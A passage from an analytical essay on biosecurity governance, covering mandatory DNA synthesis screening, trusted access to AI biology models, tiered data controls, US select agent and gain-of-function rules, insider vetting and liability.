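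A House bill with a similar purpose followed on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists it as with the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Bills not passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will lapse. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, with rules that cover every supplier whether or not the buyer has federal money.

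Mandatory screening of DNA orders has better prospects than most regulation, because large American DNA companies support a law for the whole market. Careful suppliers now compete with firms that save money by not screening. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from June. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers, so screening could spread without a treaty. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

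The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but it is only guidance. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers might amend existing laws to require screening. One option would make companies verify that their customers are legitimate and inform the authorities.

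The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act goes further. It would require screening and reporting for "products of concern", according to the legislative tracker BILL. The Commission argues that differing or missing national rules on products such as the DNA of dangerous pathogens are a problem for the whole Union. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions* reports that health ministers held their first debate on the Act on 16 June 2026, so it was still at an early stage.

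The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, recommends treating these products like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs and licensing the people allowed to receive them (EESC, 2026). Suppliers would no longer have to judge from an order whether a stranger seemed honest, because strangers couldn't buy the product.

### Trusted access

AI companies have started to do something similar with their models. Under trusted access, a company checks a person's identity and institution before letting them use the full model. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, this way in April 2026, and Teran lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among its first users. Axios reported in August that Anthropic excludes protein design and other research biology from general access to its most capable model.

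Requiring an AI company's users to show an institutional affiliation and a purpose should stop nearly all novices and anyone else who can't do so. It lets through a qualified scientist with a hidden aim and anyone who gains control of a trusted user's account. It also shuts out some honest people, such as independent researchers and scientists in countries the company doesn't serve.

The early evidence is mixed. Anthropic has found seven Chinese laboratories copying its public models but has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it keeps from the general public, although it might have missed some. But Teran writes that when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted cybersecurity partners, reports of unauthorised access appeared within days of the announcement.

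NTI has proposed similar rules, which it calls managed access, for biological AI tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises the January report by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello. Carter and Butchello divide tools into four levels of risk. The lowest would include a program that predicts how proteins interact. The highest would include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and on experimental data about what those genomes do. Users of the safest tools would need no check, while users of the riskiest would have to document their project and work under institutional oversight.

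Carter and Butchello also recommend that developers run a tool on their own computers for others to use, instead of publishing its weights. The developer can then monitor use and keep the safeguards in place, and people without powerful computers can use the tool.

The blog post's main doubt is whether academics have enough incentive to restrict access to their tools. Universities promote academics partly for publishing open software, and the author, who sits on promotion committees, expects most committees to give little credit for a restricted release. Running a service for years also costs money that a small laboratory may not have. Since academics develop many of these tools, the proposal may fail unless funders pay for the service and universities reward restricted releases.

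### Tiered access to biological data

Other controls act earlier still, on a model's training data. In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on laboratory safety levels. A dataset's level would depend on how much it could help an AI model gain worrying abilities, and each level would add controls to those of the level below.

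Most biological data would stay open. The restrictions would focus on new data about viruses, especially data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how it avoids the immune system. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that scientists are already used to such restrictions, because large health databases limit access to protect patients' privacy.

Restricting access to training data would stop a skilled outsider who wanted to train a dangerous model but couldn't generate the data. Few novices would try to train one, so the restriction would hinder them indirectly, by leaving fewer dangerous models to download. It would not stop researchers with approved access or anyone who can make do with public data.

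Yassif, writing for NTI, thinks trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health systems that rely on that data. But most of the data for future models doesn't exist yet, so governments and funders still have time to decide who may use it. Yassif considers it an open question whether the controls need to cover only human pathogens or much more of biology. A narrow rule might miss data that turns out to be dangerous, while a broad one would burden many harmless projects.

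The best evidence for the idea is that models do worse at tasks they have no data for. Evo 2 did badly on the viruses that its developers had left out of its training, and the protein model ESM3 became substantially worse at virus-related tasks after a similar exclusion. These results show that data matter, but they don't show that an access system would keep the data from a determined attacker, or how it would work in an outbreak, when researchers everywhere need data on a new virus immediately.

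### Does frontier biology need trusted access?

Anthropic concluded in September that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It reasoned that harmful and beneficial research can look the same in a conversation, so the company has to know who is asking and for which institution.

The five cases show that filters are not enough, but they don't show that vetting would be. All the users were working scientists, so they might well have passed a credential check if they had lived in countries that Anthropic serves.

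Vetting turns selected outsiders into insiders. If Anthropic approves a malicious applicant, it gives that person help that its filters would otherwise withhold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company offers its full model to 50,000 vetted scientists instead of ten million members of the public, and that one person in a million in each group would attack. The expected number of attackers with the full model falls from ten to 0.05. But attackers among the scientists have training and probably a laboratory. If each is 200 times as likely to succeed as an attacker from the public, the expected number of successful attacks is the same for both groups.

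Trusted access is still safer than releasing the unfiltered model to everyone, because it removes the danger from the public, and most of the vetted scientists could have used a public release anyway. Compared with giving everyone the filtered model, it adds some risk, all of it from the people the company has approved. Whether that risk is justified depends on how much good their research does and how well someone monitors them after approval.

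Anthropic's final recommendation is more moderate than the word "only" suggests, since it calls for filters on the most dangerous content and trusted access for scientists who need more. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause doesn't withdraw models that are already public. Making new releases depend on better filters suggests that Anthropic still relies heavily on them to protect against the public, even though it no longer trusts them to sort good scientists from bad ones. Better filters could make it safe to resume public releases, but they wouldn't restrict Ana once the company had exempted her.

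## Controls that act on insiders

Ana passes every control on outsiders because they mostly check whether someone has a legitimate job, and she has one. To stop her, her employer would have to vet her before giving her access or monitor her afterwards, and a funder could review her planned work. How well these measures work depends on the kind of insider. A malicious insider will lie, while a careless one breaks rules in ways that colleagues can often see. An unwitting insider would answer any question honestly but doesn't know the work's real purpose.

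### The select agent rules

Nobody in the United States may hold a select agent without registering, with a few exemptions, such as for hospital laboratories that find one in a patient's sample and soon destroy it or hand it over. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a registration covers one location and specific agents and activities, and lasts up to three years. Each organisation must name a Responsible Official, who works on site and makes sure everyone follows the rules.

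Anyone who could get hold of an agent needs federal approval, which lasts up to three years. The FBI searches electronic records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, current illegal drug use or membership of a terrorist organisation. Cleaners and repair staff without approval need an approved escort wherever they could reach an agent.

Stricter rules apply to Tier 1, the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. The government created this tier in 2012, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). Organisations that hold Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. Another part of the eCFR requires them to brief staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. Anyone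 with unescorted access to the smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

| Control | What it involves | Malicious insider | Careless insider | Unwitting insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Government approval and inspections | Barely: the government learns where the agents are | Yes: inspectors look for lapses | No |
| FBI check | A records search every three years | Only someone with a disqualifying record | Rarely | No |
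| Suitability checks (Tier 1 only) | Assessment before access, then monitoring and reports from colleagues | Sometimes, if there are signs and someone acts on them | Yes | Rarely |
| Inventory | Locked storage, records, and a full audit when a collection moves, a lead scientist arrives or leaves, or something goes missing | Weakly | Yes | No |

Only the suitability checks are likely to catch a malicious person with a clean record, and their quality depends on the institution. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests performance reviews, health evaluations and periodic checks of criminal records and visas, but lets each institution choose its own methods, so one university might have a committee discuss worrying reports while another might have everyone sign a form once a year.

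The checks could occasionally protect an unwitting insider, since the Federal Select Agent Program treats people as a threat if others manipulate them into providing access or expertise. But a colleague would have to notice the manipulation, which is hard if the outsider looks like an ordinary research partner.

### People refused and samples lost

The newest annual report in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covers 2024. At the end of that year, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, 119 of which could hold Tier 1 agents, and 8,902 people with approved access. It granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a formal ruling about their mental health. None was refused over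 links to terrorism. Four appealed, and all lost.

The refusal rate has been low for a long time. In 2009 the National Research Council reported 192 refusals out of 31,349 applications, or about 0.6%. NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, took a similarly low rate as evidence that institutions were screening people extremely well before they applied. The Council cautioned that the same figures could mean the check was too lax, and that nobody could tell which without knowing how many dangerous people had applied.

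Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. Eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping problems, such as someone using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the sample. These reports are more reassuring about carelessness than about theft, because a laboratory can report only the thefts it notices, and an inventory of living material can still look correct after someone takes a small amount.

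Accidents were much more common, with 273 reports of releases, meaning that someone may have been exposed at work or that an agent escaped its main containment. Most reports came from unregistered laboratories, which often handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. Nobody fell ill. The rules clearly keep the government well informed about mistakes, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures whether the rules have ever stopped an attack.

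### Should biologists face nuclear-style vetting?

Reliability programmes for people who work with nuclear weapons go much further than a records search, and can include background investigations, psychological evaluations, credit checks, lie detector, drug and alcohol tests, and continuing monitoring. After the FBI concluded in 2008 that an Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether people with access to select agents should go through a similar programme.

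NSABB advised against a national programme. It judged the insider threat to be "likely quite small based on history", and argued that guarding laboratories could remove only part of the danger because most select agents also occur in nature. Unlike nuclear weapons research, which was secret from the beginning, almost all research on select agents is unclassified, and much of it happens at universities. NSABB worried that strict vetting might push talented young scientists into other fields, or the research into countries with weaker rules. It even thought vetting could increase the insider threat by isolating these researchers from other scientists.

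Its alternative was a "culture of responsibility", in which leaders take security seriously and staff feel able to raise concerns. NSABB's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011), a draft report, described what this would involve. Employers would talk to an applicant's previous supervisors instead of relying on letters of recommendation. Institutions would protect both those who report concerns and the people they report. Anyone going through a difficult time could step back from dangerous work without punishment or stigma. This last idea is particularly sensible because people are more likely to report a colleague, or themselves, if the result is a break rather than the end of a career.

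Critics such as Culp reply that a rare attack could still kill very many people, and doubt that vetting drives scientists away. There is still little evidence on whether it does. The number of registered organisations has generally fallen since 2015, which might suggest that the rules are a burden, but the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

Stricter vetting might have stopped Ivins in the anthrax case, but the Army had already overlooked warnings in its own files, and more tests would not have helped if nobody read the results. A culture of responsibility has the same weakness, since it relies on colleagues who may dismiss warning signs.

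### Can screening predict misuse?

There is very little evidence that screening staff can reduce the insider threat. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) found almost no evidence that the extra tests used in nuclear programmes identify people who pose an insider threat, and it acknowledged in its 2011 draft that nobody can directly measure a fall in insider attacks. Attacks are so rare that a laboratory with excellent screening and one with no screening would probably both have none.

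Malicious insiders are so rare that false alarms are unavoidable when screening for them. The National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical lie detector test of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. If the test is sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees will also fail. If the government adjusts it so that only about 40 people fail, eight of the ten spies will pass.

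The problem is worse in biology because there are probably even fewer attackers. Suppose one of the 8,902 people with access to select agents is planning an attack, and the government gives each of them the more sensitive test. The test would have an 80% chance of catching the attacker, but about 1,400 innocent people would also fail it. Investigating them all would be expensive, and dismissing them would remove about a sixth of the workforce.

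Screening can also have side effects. The Council warned that people who find it unfair may become resentful, though it knew of no clear evidence that this changes how they behave. Employers may also relax other safeguards because they trust the test too much.

Some additional checks may still be useful. The Council found too little evidence that drug tests would significantly reduce the insider threat, but thought the government could consider them for the highest-risk agents if it divided the list of agents into tiers. The government has since divided the list, but the security rules for Tier 1, the highest-risk tier, don't require a drug test.

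Ongoing monitoring of staff is probably more promising than stricter tests before hiring, because insiders such as the computer saboteurs often worry colleagues before they act. Both produce false alarms, but a manager can respond to a report with a conversation or a temporary change of duties, while an applicant who fails a test may not be hired.

### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the most dangerous material. A malicious scientist would have to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Since few insider crimes seem to be conspiracies, many malicious insiders would probably struggle to find help. The second person could also catch a careless mistake or call for help after an accident. But the rule does little to stop an unwitting insider, because both people would believe the work was harmless.

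In a 2011 draft, NSABB called the rule "potentially useful" but did not recommend it for every laboratory, and it took the same view of video monitoring. The board considered both measures hard to do well, possibly too expensive and likely to have unintended consequences, so it wanted each institution to decide whether to use them.

Under a two-person rule, the second person has to understand the experiment well enough to notice something wrong, and has to be available at night if the experiment runs that late. It also means that two people could be exposed in an accident. Cameras avoid this added exposure, but someone who understands the work has to watch the recordings. Otherwise, cameras are mainly useful for investigating an attack afterwards, though the fear of being identified might deter some people.

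NSABB's position is reasonable for most of the select agent list. It is weaker for the few agents that could start an epidemic, where one successful attack could cost far more than paying a second scientist for years. The smallpox rules already go further and require monitored cameras and round-the-clock guards as well as the Top Secret clearance. So the disagreement is partly about how many other agents deserve similar protection.

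### Reviewing dangerous research

Research reviewers judge whether an experiment is a good idea, which vetting the researcher for trustworthiness does not cover. Review is one of the few controls that can help an unwitting insider, because it requires someone else to think about how the results could be misused. It might have helped the scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, who had never considered that their drug-discovery software could design poisons.

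In 2024, the US government combined its rules on dual-use research and on making pathogens more dangerous into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, a White House order called for that policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came more than 14 months after the order.

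*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread, and that could seriously harm society. The policy would probably rule out federal funding for the bird flu studies that caused the dispute in 2011. It also bans funding for research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern.

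Research that might cross the line goes through several reviews:

| Stage | Who reviews | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The lead scientist | Decides whether the work could count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirms the answer in writing |
| Before applying, if it could | The lead scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution | Compare the risks with the benefits |
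| While the agency considers funding | A single independent body for the whole government | Recommends whether to fund the work, ideally within 90 days |
| During the research | The scientist and the institution's committee | Check at least once a year that the safety plan is working, and stop if the danger increases |

If the work unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can cost the scientist and the institution their federal funding and bar them from receiving more for up to five years, which gives careless researchers a strong reason to pay attention.

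The policy is much weaker against a malicious scientist, who could describe a harmless project and do something else. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared safe, but an audit of the paperwork might not reveal a secret experiment. Unwitting insiders are somewhat better protected, because scientists have to name their main collaborators, including foreign ones, and the funding agency checks the collaborators' affiliations. A collaborator with a hidden purpose would probably still pass this check if they worked at a reputable institution.

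Federal oversight has a large gap in privately funded work. A university that receives federal life sciences money must assess all its research, whoever pays for it, and report any potentially dangerous privately funded work to its main federal funder every year. But a company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. An interagency group is to explore new laws or regulations for private research.

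Scientists disagree about whether the policy will work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, quoted in the same article, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. About 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. Roughly half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

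In late 2026 the system was still in transition. The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous work continues until the guidance and reviews are in place.

A separate draft policy from the National Institutes of Health focuses on accidents. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety rules from genetically engineered material to all biological hazards and strengthening the local committees that enforce them. These changes would mainly affect careless insiders.

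### Computer work is mostly exempt

The July policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A proposal needs review once it includes plans to make or modify an agent that could meet the definition. The policy would not stop Ana from training an AI model on her laboratory's virus data and publishing the weights, but she might need a review if she then applied for money to build one of the model's designs.

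Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to monitor AI in biology rather than ban funding for it. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to follow developments.

There are good reasons for the exemption. A computer model can't infect anyone, and so much of modern biology uses computation that reviewing it all would overwhelm the committees. But waiting until someone wants to build a design works only if that person is subject to review. Once Ana has published her model, someone with private money or in another country can use it without review by an American committee. The policy already treats information as potentially hazardous, which makes the broad exemption harder to defend. A narrower exemption could require review before scientists release models trained on the most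 dangerous data, and still cover other computational work.

### Controls on AI companies' own staff

AI companies mostly set their own rules for insiders, and there can be many insiders. Roughly 50,000 contract workers could use Anthropic's models without the biological filters applied to the public. That is more than five times the number of people approved to handle select agents, such as anthrax, in the United States. An unfiltered chatbot is much less dangerous than anthrax, so vetting these workers as strictly would be excessive.

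Published security standards concentrate on stopping staff from stealing model weights. RAND's 2024 report, which set out the five security levels, recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running a programme to detect insider threats.

Anthropic has adopted a form of the two-person rule. When it introduced stronger security in May 2025, it announced that two people would have to authorise access to model weights and that it would limit how much data could leave its systems. A thief would then need a second person's approval, and copying the weights, which are a very large file, would take longer and be easier to notice. These measures also make it less likely that one person's carelessness would expose the weights.

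But the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic excluded from its standard that month included staff with access to the systems that process the weights, who are best placed to steal them. The two-person approval probably makes theft harder for these staff too, but the exclusion means that Anthropic was not confident enough to make stopping them part of its standard.

An employee can also misuse a model without stealing it. Ben, who grades answers from an unfiltered model, could ask it dangerous questions during his normal work, and controls on the weights would not stop him. His employer could log his questions and run the public filter in the background to alert a reviewer without blocking his work. It could also limit unfiltered biology work to the few people who need it. These measures would guard against both malicious and careless staff, provided that someone reviews the alerts.

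Protecting staff from being deceived is harder. An employee might approve a scientist for trusted access without knowing that the scientist wants a weapon. A second reviewer could catch an obvious mistake, but would see the same respectable application and might approve it too.

Delaney and colleagues propose confidential reports to regulators, which would be more useful if regulators could also test the controls. Select agent laboratories already undergo announced and unannounced inspections, and only the totals are published, so regulators can do some outside checking without revealing weaknesses to attackers.

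### Liability and insurance

The threat of having to pay for harm could make organisations supervise their insiders better. The July research policy uses this threat by making compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act. Under that law, an organisation that knowingly makes false statements to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss. Deliberately ignoring the truth can count as knowing, but an honest mistake does not. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which gives colleagues a financial reason to speak up.

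Companies without federal money can face ordinary lawsuits. In the United States, an employer usually isn't responsible for an employee's crime that is unrelated to the job, but the employer may be liable if it hired or supervised that person negligently. The family of Robert Stevens, the first person to die in the anthrax attacks, sued the federal government for failing to secure its anthrax, and the government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting fault.

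That case also shows the limits of lawsuits. It took years and depended on investigators linking the spores to a laboratory. Victims cannot sue if nobody can trace an epidemic to its source. The damage could also be far more than a company can pay. Righetti's model uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which would come to $2.5 trillion at $1 million per death. Almost any company would go bankrupt long before paying that, so companies have too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

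Insurance could give AI companies some financial incentive to guard against misuse by insiders. An insurer that would have to pay for an attack would want to know who can use the model without its safety filters and who reads the logs of its use, and could charge a careless company more. But insurers usually set prices using past claims, and there are almost none for biological attacks. They also often limit their payments or exclude terrorism. The US has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring plant operators to carry insurance, making the industry share the cost of a large accident and capping its total liability.

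A similar scheme for AI companies or high-risk laboratories would mostly affect careless organisations. The employer's insurance costs are unlikely to deter a malicious employee, but the employer might watch that employee more closely to keep those costs down. Liability does much less about unwitting insiders, because a court is unlikely to find a company negligent for missing a purpose that its staff couldn't reasonably have known about.
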